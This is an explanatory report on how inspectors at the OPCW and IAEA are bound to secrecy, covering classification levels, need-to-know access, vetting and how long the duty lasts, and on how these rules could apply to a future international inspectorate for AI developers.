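# Confidentiality duties of staff in international AI inspection and verification bodies

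## What inspection bodies do and why their staff must keep secrets

The staff of an international inspection body check, on site or by remote monitoring, whether states and companies keep rules they have agreed to. Inspectors enter chemical plants, nuclear facilities and sometimes military bases, where they see processes, records and equipment unrelated to those rules. They therefore owe a duty of confidentiality, which continues after they leave the job. They may not pass on, without authority, information that the inspected state or the head of the body has designated as confidential. Proposals to inspect AI developers and data centres in a similar way multiplied during 2026, but no international body does this yet. Inspectors have been bound to secrecy longest in chemical and nuclear arms control.

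### The OPCW and the IAEA

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Its inspectors watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles, a job that ended in 2023, and they visit ordinary chemical plants that handle substances useful for making weapons. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the number of inspectors at about 100. They are international civil servants who work for the organisation's Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, not for any government. Their reports go to the Secretariat and the inspected state. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, the Secretariat must, where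 necessary, make a report less sensitive before sending it any further. Member states routinely receive one another's declarations, along with general reports on the results of verification.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has a wider role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides it into three tasks: developing standards for nuclear safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting nuclear research and sharing its benefits. Safeguards are the checks that a state has not diverted nuclear material from civil use to weapons. The agency employs its own inspectors, who measure the material a state has declared and rely on cameras and seals that stay in place between visits. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to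 Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It tells the inspected state what it found. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and the Board can refer a state that breaks its obligations to the United Nations Security Council.

### The disclosure bargain

Neither organisation has police powers. A state joins by choice and can obstruct or leave, and a company that dislikes the terms can press its government to stay out. States and companies will open a site only if they expect the inspectors to keep what they see there secret. Yet the inspection is for the benefit of governments that were not present. They have to decide whether to believe the result, and they will not be reassured if the body tells them nothing.

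The OPCW annex protects both the inspected party and the other member states. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, inspectors may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance, and the inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. A state may shield sensitive equipment and papers only if it still demonstrates that it is keeping the treaty, and the Secretariat must regularly give member states the data they need to be confident of one another's compliance. Because staff must keep secrets, inspectors can be allowed to see far more than they may disclose, so they can vouch for a site in a way that neither its owner nor a rival government could.

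An inspection body can lose trust if inspections are misused or if it keeps too much secret. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, warned that states which used inspections for purposes other than checking compliance would breed the distrust that ruins arms control agreements. But Greco thought the IAEA's problem was too much secrecy. Cases of alleged misconduct by its staff had been few and not very significant, while the agency treated its verification results as confidential and faced growing calls to tell the public more. Greco concluded that too strict a secrecy regime can undermine confidence in a treaty. Also in 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed. That failure only partly supports Greco's conclusion, because it owed more to limits on where inspectors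 could go than to limits on what the agency could publish.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspection

Chemical manufacturers had reason to keep inspectors out, because someone who checks that a plant makes no nerve agent may also learn the yield of a process, the catalyst it depends on or the name of a customer. Even so, by the late 1980s the main Western trade associations had declared support in principle for the treaty, while insisting on protection for confidential business information. Greco links the renewed negotiations to international pressure after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and to better relations between Washington and Moscow. Industry representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and in June 1991 the associations gave them joint proposals for verifying that plants were not making weapons.

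Before committing themselves to the draft treaty, governments rehearsed its procedures at their own plants and bases. These national trial inspections helped turn support in principle into workable terms. According to Greco, several of the resulting reports found that cooperation between the inspection team and the people running the site was fundamental to settling confidentiality problems quickly. Britain held four trials at military facilities using random selective access, in which inspectors see only a sample of the site. The British government concluded that inspectors could do their work even where nuclear weapons were stored, without learning the site's secrets. Other countries' trials at ammunition depots pointed to instruments that inspectors could use to answer their question without exposing anything else. The United States used two of its trials to test a staged approach, in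 which inspectors take a more intrusive step only if a milder one has left doubts.

Governments ran these exercises on their own bases, so the exercises revealed little about what a hostile inspector might learn. They did show that a team could judge compliance without seeing everything at a site. The treaty adopted this idea as managed access, in which negotiated limits restrict what inspectors see but still let them reach a finding.

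Industry also attached conditions to its acceptance. The European chemical industry council, CEFIC, wanted one proposed type of additional inspection limited to the most dangerous class of chemicals, partly to avoid losing confidential information. Companies strongly favoured agreements that would fix the procedures for each plant in advance, a system Greco considered too costly. Some governments were harder to persuade than the companies. Several non-aligned states resisted mandatory inspections at another state's request, and officials in the US administration were leaning towards a limited right of refusal. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, gave states no right to refuse such an inspection but let them manage the inspectors' access. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American chemical trade association lobbied for it.

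### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. From 1995 a group of its member states, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a protocol that would have added an organisation to handle declarations, visit declared sites and investigate suspected violations. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, printed and assessed the draft confidentiality rules as they stood early that year.

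Much of the draft followed the chemical treaty, and some parts were stricter. The new organisation could not have handled any confidential data until the member states had approved its secrecy regime. A state's own classification of its information would have bound the organisation. States and staff would have chosen a classification by weighing the harm that disclosure could do to a state or a company and the advantage it could give someone else. The Secretariat would have logged every consultation of a confidential file and kept the log for ten years. Individual secrecy agreements would have had no end date, whereas those under the chemical treaty run for five years after a staff member leaves. If a leak harmed a company, its government could have taken the dispute to a special commission.

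By February 2000, negotiators had nearly agreed on the confidentiality provisions. Pearson and Sims counted four sets of square brackets, which marked disputed wording, in the confidentiality article and six in its annex. They saw a clear political will to finish the whole protocol before a review conference in 2001.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiation collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Verification was difficult because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous agent quickly, with equipment that also makes vaccines. Visits to declared sites might therefore find nothing and make a state that was cheating appear compliant. The United States also wanted to shield its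 own biodefence research from foreign visitors and to keep the export controls that supplier states coordinated among themselves, which some developing countries hoped the protocol would loosen.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the trade association of the large drug companies, had also opposed routine visits to its members' plants. Biotechnology companies were especially worried about samples, because a competitor can regrow a valuable production strain from a trace of it. It is hard to tell how much the industry's opposition affected the decision, since the biodefence agencies also wanted to keep visitors out. Better drafting of the confidentiality clauses would probably not have saved the text, because they were already among its more settled parts, and a promise of secrecy gives limited reassurance to a company whose most valuable asset could be carried out on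 a swab.

### Where AI inspection stands in late 2026

No international inspectorate for AI existed in early December 2026, but parts of one were taking shape, mostly inside companies and with their consent. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The first step of his plan was for companies to take in outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation based on five principles, including one on embedded evaluators and another on testing and auditing.

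The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

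A small version of the disclosure bargain already exists. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see it instead and report their reasoned conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR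 had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument, as member states have to trust the OPCW.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose its evaluators and negotiated their access, while a state that has joined the chemical weapons treaty cannot choose its inspector. There were also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its September announcement about a second evaluator.

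There is less in place between governments. The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). One of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not mention an inspectorate or explain who would employ the experts. Krasodomski cautions that the plan needs both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). Researchers have gone further, and a few have drafted treaties. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, and they set aside whether the great powers would agree to it.

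### What an AI inspector might check

Most proposals start with the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. By 2024 several governments had settled on 10^26 operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny. A developer would declare a run above the threshold in advance, and an inspector would compare the declaration with usage reports from the data centre. Belfield describes a way to do part of this remotely. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. All this assumes, as Belfield acknowledged, that computing power remains the main driver of progress. If better methods let a smaller run produce an equally capable model, a count of operations is less informative.

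Inspectors might also check where the chips are. They could count the chips in a hall and look for signs of tampering, such as a disabled location tracker. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuously monitoring electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and sending inspectors to a site when something looks wrong or a state asks. Inspectors would also routinely visit the most important facilities.

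An inspector could also check a company's safety test results by comparing what it has published with what independent testers find, and could examine whether its security would prevent theft. This requires access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

These checks expose very different amounts of information. A puzzle sent to a chip gives away almost nothing, while a usage report may reveal when a company's next model is due, and the location of a data centre that does military work may be a state secret. Someone who sits with a developer's engineers to understand a safety test may pick up an algorithmic insight, a method for building or training models that gives the company an advantage. The insight may be short enough to remember, so searching bags at the exit will not catch it. Andersson Sundén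 and colleagues add that AI companies would want to hire these same people. They put the pay of an IAEA or OPCW inspector at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer on advanced AI. They also point out that a chemical inspector can check whether a banned substance is present, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and would probably need to see more of what the developer most wants to protect in order to do so.

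## Deciding which information is confidential and who may see it

Before an inspection body can bind its staff to secrecy, it has to decide which information the duty covers, how strictly to guard it and who may see it. The OPCW annex sets out the principles. In May 1997, member states adopted a policy on confidentiality that added the working rules, and the OPCW (2017) has since revised it.

The policy's definition of information covers almost anything an inspector can learn, including documents, computer files, samples, dust on a filter and whatever a person notices while on the site. It also covers false information. By default, none of this goes beyond the organisation and its member governments, even if nobody has marked it as confidential. The markings control how people within the organisation and those governments handle it.

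### How information becomes confidential

Information can become confidential in two ways. The state that supplied it, and to which it refers, can designate it as confidential without giving reasons. It is also confidential if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to that state or to the mechanisms for implementing the treaty. A company cannot designate a document as confidential itself and has to persuade its government to do so.

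The Director-General, or a delegate, weighs four factors:

1. the damage that disclosure could do to a member state, to a company or person in it, or to the treaty or the organisation;
2. the particular or selective advantage that disclosure could give to a person, a state or a company;
3. the basic requirement that verification be effective;
4. the benefit of spreading general information about how the treaty is working, which helps people to accept it and find it credible.

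Damage and advantage are reasons for secrecy, while the other two factors are reasons against it. Advantage needs its own entry because the owner of the disclosed information may not notice any damage. For example, a competitor that learns a reaction temperature may save months of trials while the plant that discovered it keeps running as before. The policy contains no formula for weighing the factors against each other. States may consider the same factors when they designate their own information, but do not have to.

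A state may not use a designation to conceal a violation, or to stop the Secretariat from passing on data that the treaty entitles other member states to receive. The policy gives the Director-General no express power to strike out a label because it hides something. But a confidential mark does not prevent the Secretariat from using a record to judge compliance. A state that stamps an incriminating record therefore gets tighter handling of that record and little else, provided the inspectors have already seen it. (Whether a state can keep them from seeing it is a question of site access.)

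### The three levels

Once information is confidential, someone has to set its classification level. This choice depends only on the damage that disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give. The OPCW has three levels, each with its own harm test.

*Restricted*, the lowest classification, covers information whose disclosure would harm the effectiveness or credibility of the treaty, or the interests of a state, a company or a person. Examples are general reports on verification results, routine confidential letters between governments and the Secretariat, and internal working papers that are not especially sensitive.

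Information is *Protected* if its disclosure may cause substantial damage to the same interests. This category includes unpublished technical information about a production process, general facts about a company's costs, the Secretariat's plans for an inspection (including travel arrangements), and most inspection reports.

*Highly Protected* is for information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy. The examples include samples and the results of analysing them, process flow diagrams, site photographs, and a detailed list of customers with the quantities each bought.

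The tests are loose. No figures define "prejudicial", "substantial" or "serious", and the wording shifts from what disclosure *would* do at the lowest level to what it *may* do at the middle level, then back to *would* at the top. Staff and governments have to rely heavily on the examples, which are also open to interpretation. A state's annual declaration is an example at all three levels, depending on how sensitive the state thinks it is.

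An item's classification level determines how carefully people must store, copy and carry it. To copy a Highly Protected document, for instance, a staff member normally needs the recorded consent of a senior colleague. The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes two computer networks, one without an internet connection for higher-risk confidential information and one with a connection for the rest.

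The state that provides confidential information chooses its classification level, and OPCW (2008) guidance for national officials confirms that the state has ultimate authority over this choice. If information looks confidential but arrives unmarked, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and promptly consults the state. For a document written inside the Secretariat, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. The proposed level must be at least as high as the level of the most sensitive source used. It may have to be higher, because combining sources can reveal something that no single source does.

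### Secrets seen by accident

An inspector who walks through a plant to look at one reactor will see other things on the way, including some that the state shows on purpose to prove that a suspicious building is harmless. The annex bans recording this incidental information, and the OPCW policy also forbids inspectors to pass it on. They must treat it as at least Highly Protected until the inspected state specifies otherwise. The same level applies if the information reaches headquarters, whether by mistake or by agreement. The high default makes sense because a visiting chemist is unlikely to know what a trade secret is worth.

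The rule depends on which information is relevant to compliance, and the policy leaves that to judgement in each case. For AI, relevance would depend on the restriction that the body enforces. If it restricts the size of training runs, a clever training method is incidental, and an inspector who overhears it should write nothing down. The same method may be evidence if the body restricts what models can do.

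The IAEA's safeguards rules are simpler. A general safeguards document from the 1960s, reprinted in IAEA (2026), obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may disclose these secrets, and any other confidential information they learn through safeguards, only to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General authorises because their safeguards duties require it. This is a need-to-know rule with no levels of confidentiality. IAEA (2025) includes a chapter on assessing impact and classifying sensitive information, but this guidance is for states rather than the agency's own inspectors. An AI inspection body that copied only the 1960s document would have a rule for who may see confidential information, but would still have to decide how much protection each item needs.

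### Sorting the secrets of an AI developer

The table below illustrates how the OPCW's harm tests could apply to seven kinds of information an AI inspector might see. It also covers how long the harm would last and whether the inspector needs the information at all. No inspection body has adopted these levels.

| Information | Who suffers from disclosure | How long the harm lasts | Does the inspector need it? | Illustrative level |
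|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; anyone whom a misused copy could hurt | Commercial harm until rivals have better models; misuse for as long as the model is dangerous | Needs to test the model, rarely needs a copy | Highly Protected, and left on site |
| Algorithmic insights | The developer; possibly its home state | Until rivals discover or publish the method | Usually not | Highly Protected, with no notes |
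| Training data | The developer; authors; people whose details are in it | Years, or a lifetime for personal details | A summary, seldom the data | Protected for a summary, Highly Protected for the data |
| Customer data | Customers and the people they write about | Up to a lifetime | Almost never, since totals will do | Highly Protected |
| Chip counts | The developer; the state, if the site does military work | Months for the number, years for a secret location | Yes | Protected |
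| Security arrangements | The developer; anyone whom stolen weights could hurt | Until the developer changes them | Yes, if the rules cover security | Highly Protected |
| Dangerous-capability test results | The developer; the public, if the details would help an attacker | The finding dates with the model, but the details may stay dangerous for decades | Yes | Restricted for the finding, Highly Protected for the details |

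Model weights are a fairly easy case. A leak would do great harm, but inspectors can run their tests on the developer's own machines, so the body never needs to hold a copy. Security arrangements are just as sensitive, because a list of weaknesses would help someone steal the weights. But an inspector who has to judge the security must learn about it, so keeping that information safe depends entirely on how the body handles it afterwards.

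Customer data has a close parallel in the chemical rules, which put a detailed customer list at the top level of confidentiality. An AI developer's records may be more personal, since they can include what users typed. These users are not party to the inspection and may never learn that it took place.

Algorithmic insights fit the scheme badly, because nobody can label what an inspector remembers. An inspector who counts operations may still need some idea of how efficient the developer's methods are, since the count alone can mislead. A ratio might be enough. For example, the developer could show that a run now takes a third of the computation it took a year ago, without explaining how it achieved the reduction.

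Inspectors need chip counts, and other governments will want some version of them too. The confidentiality level could depend on the degree of detail, with a national total at Restricted and the count for each hall at Protected or above.

Test results have to be split into the finding and the details behind it. Other governments have a strong claim to know that a model has exceeded a danger threshold, because that is a finding about compliance, but they do not need the prompts that produced working instructions for a weapon. The developer may well object that disclosing even the finding will lose it customers. That loss would meet the test for Restricted information, which requires only prejudice to a company's interests. Without the rule against concealing violations, the scheme would therefore protect the results that the inspection was meant to reveal.

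Two OPCW defaults would need changing for this material. One is the annex's rule that the organisation may release any information if the state it refers to expressly consents. This works when the harm from release would fall on that state and its companies. But stolen weights or attack instructions could hurt people in countries that had no say, so an AI inspection body might require a second consent, perhaps from its own head, before sharing such material further.

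The other default is that a label has no time limit under the policy unless the state sets one, even though the OPCW annex requires criteria for how long secrecy is justified. A chip count from three years ago is of little use to a rival, but someone's medical conversation with a chatbot from that time is still private. It would be better to give each kind of information its own expiry or review date from the start.

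### Need-to-know

After an item is classified, the organisation must still decide who may see it. Under the OPCW policy, access to confidential information depends on a person's tasks, and nobody in the Secretariat or the governing bodies has a right to it because of rank. Every post has a written description of the access it requires. For Highly Protected material, the Secretariat must also specify the permitted access in writing for each case. Only certain senior managers can grant access, and only to people they supervise, with the Director-General as the final arbiter.

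The Secretariat records who has seen each item and when. It also notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. The case-by-case approach does not apply to member states, because their need to know one another's compliance data is unconditional, whatever the data's confidentiality level.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any one year, independently of everyone else. (The figure is invented.) The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is then 0.995. The chance that *n* people all keep it for *t* years is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* × *t* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

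1 − 0.995^(*n* × *t*).

If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%, for a group of 10. For 100 people, roughly the size of the OPCW's whole inspectorate, it is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Taking 90 people off the access list would bring the risk back down to 22%, and is much easier than using vetting and training alone to cut each person's yearly chance of leaking from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

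If all 100 people need to work with the material, the body could divide it into ten parts and show each part to a different group of ten. The chance of a leak somewhere is still 92%, but any given part has only a 22% chance of getting out, and one leaker can reveal no more than a tenth of the material. This helps protect a large archive of inspection files, but it does much less for an algorithmic insight, which may be a single idea that staff can't use in pieces.

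Real leaks are unlikely to be independent. One intelligence service may approach several inspectors, and one badly secured computer can expose many people's files at once. If the average risk per person is the same, this clustering lowers the chance of any leak, but when leaks do happen, several are likely to happen together. The formula is more useful as an argument for short access lists than as a forecast.

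Member states' handling of confidential information appears to be another weak spot. The OPCW counted 40 confidentiality incidents between its 2018 review conference and late 2022. The annual number rose to 17 in 2020, possibly because so much communication moved online during the pandemic, and fell to seven in 2021. The organisation attributed almost all of these incidents to member states that had delivered confidential material in ways its policy forbids. This is somewhat reassuring about the staff, but the count would probably miss an inspector who privately told a competitor something confidential.

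Short access lists also make it harder to catch violations. An analyst who sees only a data centre's chip count cannot notice that it uses far too much electricity for that many chips. An AI inspection body would need at least a few people who can compare files across sites and companies, and a leak by one of them would do the most damage.

### When too much is secret

Several of the OPCW's rules lead to higher confidentiality levels. Unmarked sensitive information from a site starts at the top level, and a new document takes the level of its most sensitive source. The Secretariat cannot lower the level of a state's information without that state's written consent. The people who choose levels also have their own reasons to be cautious, since they may get the blame if they set a level too low and the information leaks, while setting it too high mostly makes their colleagues' work harder.

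Handling classified material can be a considerable burden. Under the OPCW guidance of 2008, governments were not to send it by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. An accredited representative had to make an appointment and hand the document over in a particular room at headquarters, in front of two staff members. This is reasonable for a process diagram, but a government that had to do it for every routine letter would soon be tempted to use e-mail, which may explain some of the incidents in 2020.

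A confidentiality label can also remain in place after it has served its purpose. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) named seven of the eight states that had declared chemical weapons. It called the eighth "a State Party" because that state had asked for its name to be highly protected information. The declared stockpiles have been destroyed, and arms control analysts have long identified the unnamed state as South Korea. The label now does little to keep the name secret, though the state may still value the lack of official confirmation.

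The policy contains some remedies for over-classification. The Director-General must periodically review the labels on the Secretariat's own documents. An author can mark a document paragraph by paragraph, or put the confidential parts in an annex, so that the rest can circulate more freely. States also have less reason to over-classify than they may think, since the Secretariat controls even unclassified submissions and does not publish them without the state's consent. In 2022 the OPCW was still working on a new information classification policy and a revised manual with fuller guidance on choosing levels.

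Careless labelling may also make it harder to punish a leak. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) hears employment disputes between many international organisations and their staff, including the OPCW and the IAEA. In June 2018 it decided the case of Malika Weaver, an official of SUEPO, the staff union at the European Patent Office (EPO). The office had demoted her, partly for forwarding to the union a letter that its sender had called confidential. According to Union Syndicale's *EPO*, a summary from the union side, the tribunal held in judgment No. 4042 that a sender's statement does not by itself make a letter confidential. It also found that the staff regulations did not prevent the disclosure and that staff representatives must have broad freedom of speech. An article on SUEPO's website adds that the EPO had been unable to define confidentiality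 clearly.

Those accounts come from the winning side. *Tribunal ILO reverses dismissals and downgrading of SUEPO leaders* (2018), a report on a Wolters Kluwer law blog, confirms that the tribunal restored Weaver's grade and awarded €25,000 in moral damages, but does not discuss the label.

Even if the unions' account is accurate, the ruling would not apply directly to inspectors. The reported ruling relied partly on Weaver being a union representative. Also, under the chemical weapons treaty, a state's designation is enough to make its information confidential, so an inspector who leaked a state's document could not easily argue that the label was unsupported. That argument would be stronger for a paper written inside the Secretariat, where the label is supposed to rest on a judgement about harm. An AI inspection body that wants to be able to punish leaks of its own papers should put the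 harm tests in its staff rules and have authors note briefly why each paper meets them.

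## Choosing inspectors and binding them to secrecy

Staff must keep information secret because of the terms of their job, since a label on a document does not by itself oblige them to. At the OPCW, the duty rests on a clause in the treaty, staff regulations and a secrecy agreement that each employee signs. The IAEA's rules start from an older and shorter clause. Both organisations also control who gets the job, and the states they inspect have a say in the choice.

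### Treaty, regulations and contract

A treaty binds the states that join it and the organisation they set up. Individual inspectors are not parties to it, so its clauses on staff secrecy bind them through their terms of employment. At the OPCW, the member states adopt the staff regulations, and the Director-General issues more detailed rules under them. Staff accept both when they accept an appointment. They also swear or affirm that they will work "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", which matches the wording of the oath in the IAEA's regulations.

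The secrecy agreement adds a personal signature, which is useful as evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concludes that two former inspectors in the Douma case knew their obligations, on the basis that they had signed secrecy agreements.

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, forbids the Director General and the staff (including the guards) to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. This duty is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector can still report a finding internally. The same paragraph forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency and commits member states not to try to influence them.

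*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that a state must consent to inspections, usually in a safeguards agreement, and that joining the agency is not enough. The secrecy promise the state receives depends on the kind of agreement. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the two main models. INFCIRC/66, the 1960s document with the need-to-know rule, puts the duty to protect secrets on each member of staff, but binds nobody until an agreement incorporates it. INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, puts the duty on the agency instead. If an inspector sold a process secret, a state with an INFCIRC/153 agreement would have a complaint against the agency, which would have to deal with the inspector under its own staff rules.

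In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text under which states give inspectors wider access. Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which must cover the conditions of staff employment and the procedure for breaches. According to a letter from Iran's ambassador, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), the negotiators drafted the protocol on the assumption that the agency would adopt the secrecy regime first or at the same time. The Board endorsed the regime in March 1997, two months before it approved the protocol. An AI inspection body that wanted deeper access to developers might also have to adopt its secrecy rules first.

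| Text | Who owes the duty | What it covers | After the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article VII.F | Director General and staff | Industrial secrets and other confidential information | No express rule |
| INFCIRC/66, paragraph 13 | Each member of staff | Commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information learned through safeguards | No express rule |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 5 | The agency | The same secrets, plus a general ban on releasing safeguards information | No express rule |
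| Model Additional Protocol, Article 15 | The agency | A secrecy regime, including employment conditions | Left to the regime |
| IAEA Staff Regulation 1.06 | Staff | Anything known through the job that is not public | Continues |
| OPCW annex, paragraph 7 | Director-General, inspectors and other staff | Confidential information, and any information from work relating to a member state | Continues |
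| OPCW Staff Regulation 1.6 | Staff | Both of the above, and anything else known through the job that is not public | Continues |
| OPCW secrecy agreement | The person who signs | Confidential information | Five years |

The broadest duties are in the staff regulations. Under the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, employees may not pass on anything they know because of their position unless it is already public or the Director-General authorises it. They may never use such information "to private advantage", and they need written approval to publish anything based on it. The IAEA's regulation also bans private use of such information.

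For an AI inspector, the ban on using confidential information may matter more than the ban on disclosing it. Suppose an inspector sees a developer abandon an expensive training method after six months, then takes a job with a rival and steers the new team away from the same method. The inspector could do this without ever mentioning the first company. The annex, which bans disclosure, might not cover this, but the regulation on private advantage probably would. A breach would be hard to prove, since an experienced engineer could have reached the same view alone. An AI body's rules should at least state that knowledge of what failed is confidential too, because a departing inspector might otherwise regard it as ordinary professional experience.

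### How long the duty lasts

The OPCW's texts set an end date for the secrecy agreement that staff sign, but not for the duty of confidentiality itself. Paragraph 7 of the OPCW annex forbids disclosure by staff "even after termination of their functions", with no time limit, and Staff Regulation 1.6 repeats the rule. Paragraph 9 separately requires secrecy agreements that cover a person's employment and the five years after it. The OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), which introduces the standard agreement, gives the same term.

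The 2020 investigation report says that the agreements and the duties under the staff regulations remain in effect after a person leaves, without mentioning a five-year limit on the agreements. This was accurate for the two people concerned, who had left in August 2018 and May 2019, because their agreements were still running. On a five-year term, the agreements would have expired in August 2023 and May 2024, while the duties under the annex and the regulations continue.

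The ban in paragraph 7 has no time limit, and a shorter contract does not cancel it. So a former inspector would have a weak case in arguing that the states would not have written a five-year term into the annex if they had meant the duty to last for life. After five years, though, the organisation can no longer make its simplest claim, that a named person broke a signed promise, and has to rely on the regulations of that person's former employer.

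Five years is a long time for most of an AI developer's commercial secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a five-year agreement would span two and a half to ten cycles. But five years is too short for customers' private records or for test results that explain how to make a weapon. An AI body could use the open-ended agreement that negotiators drafted for the biological weapons protocol and add a list of the kinds of information that former employees may discuss after a fixed period. The agreement would then contain all the dates, so nobody would have to reconcile two paragraphs of an annex.

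### Clearance, vetting and refusal

The OPCW limits access to confidential information job by job, partly because a promise of secrecy is worth more when the person making it has little to reveal. It specifies the scope of an employee's access again when it clears them. A state receives 30 days' notice before a clearance. For inspectors, this notice comes with their proposed designation, the step that makes them eligible to inspect in that state.

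The inspected state can also refuse an inspector. Under the verification annex of the chemical weapons treaty, the Secretariat sends each state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of the people it proposes. Each is accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days, and the state need not give a reason. It may also object later, but it cannot remove an inspector from the team for an inspection after receiving notice of that inspection. Without that exception, a state with something to hide could reject inspectors as they arrived.

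States have more control over the choice of inspectors under INFCIRC/153. The agency must obtain the state's consent to each inspector, and if the state objects, even years after consenting, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, however, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

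A state can use its right to refuse inspectors to protect secrets or to weaken the inspectorate. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The same tactic would do more damage to an AI inspectorate, because fewer people have the skills and many of those who do have worked for a company that some government distrusts. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the work to go on. An AI treaty could set a minimum number, for example by letting a state refuse individuals as long as 30 accepted inspectors remain.

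States' right to refuse inspectors partly makes up for the organisations' limited means of vetting. The OPCW may require an employee to disclose facts from before their appointment that bear on their suitability or integrity, but it has no police or intelligence service to check the answers. It could ask the candidate's own government, but that would give the government a way to favour people it controls. Circulating the candidates' names lets every state make its own checks, though a small state may have little information to check them against.

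The controls after appointment are more ordinary. The OPCW must advise and remind staff about security and the penalties for improper disclosure. After the 2020 investigation, it announced that the whole Secretariat would have to take confidentiality training and attest each year that they understood the requirements. The Secretariat was also reviewing its rules and comparing them with those of six other international organisations.

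Performance reviews must specifically consider how well an employee has protected confidential information. Since annual pay increments depend on satisfactory performance and conduct, an employee with a poor record can lose an increment well before facing dismissal. But managers can judge only the failures they learn about. An inspector who files every paper correctly but leaks secrets to a competitor undetected will have a better record than one who reports leaving a folder on a train. Counting prompt reporting in an employee's favour would at least avoid rewarding silence about small mistakes.

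### International staff and staff lent by governments

The OPCW and the IAEA employ their inspectors directly. Borrowing experts from governments, an approach the United Nations tried in Iraq, would be quicker.

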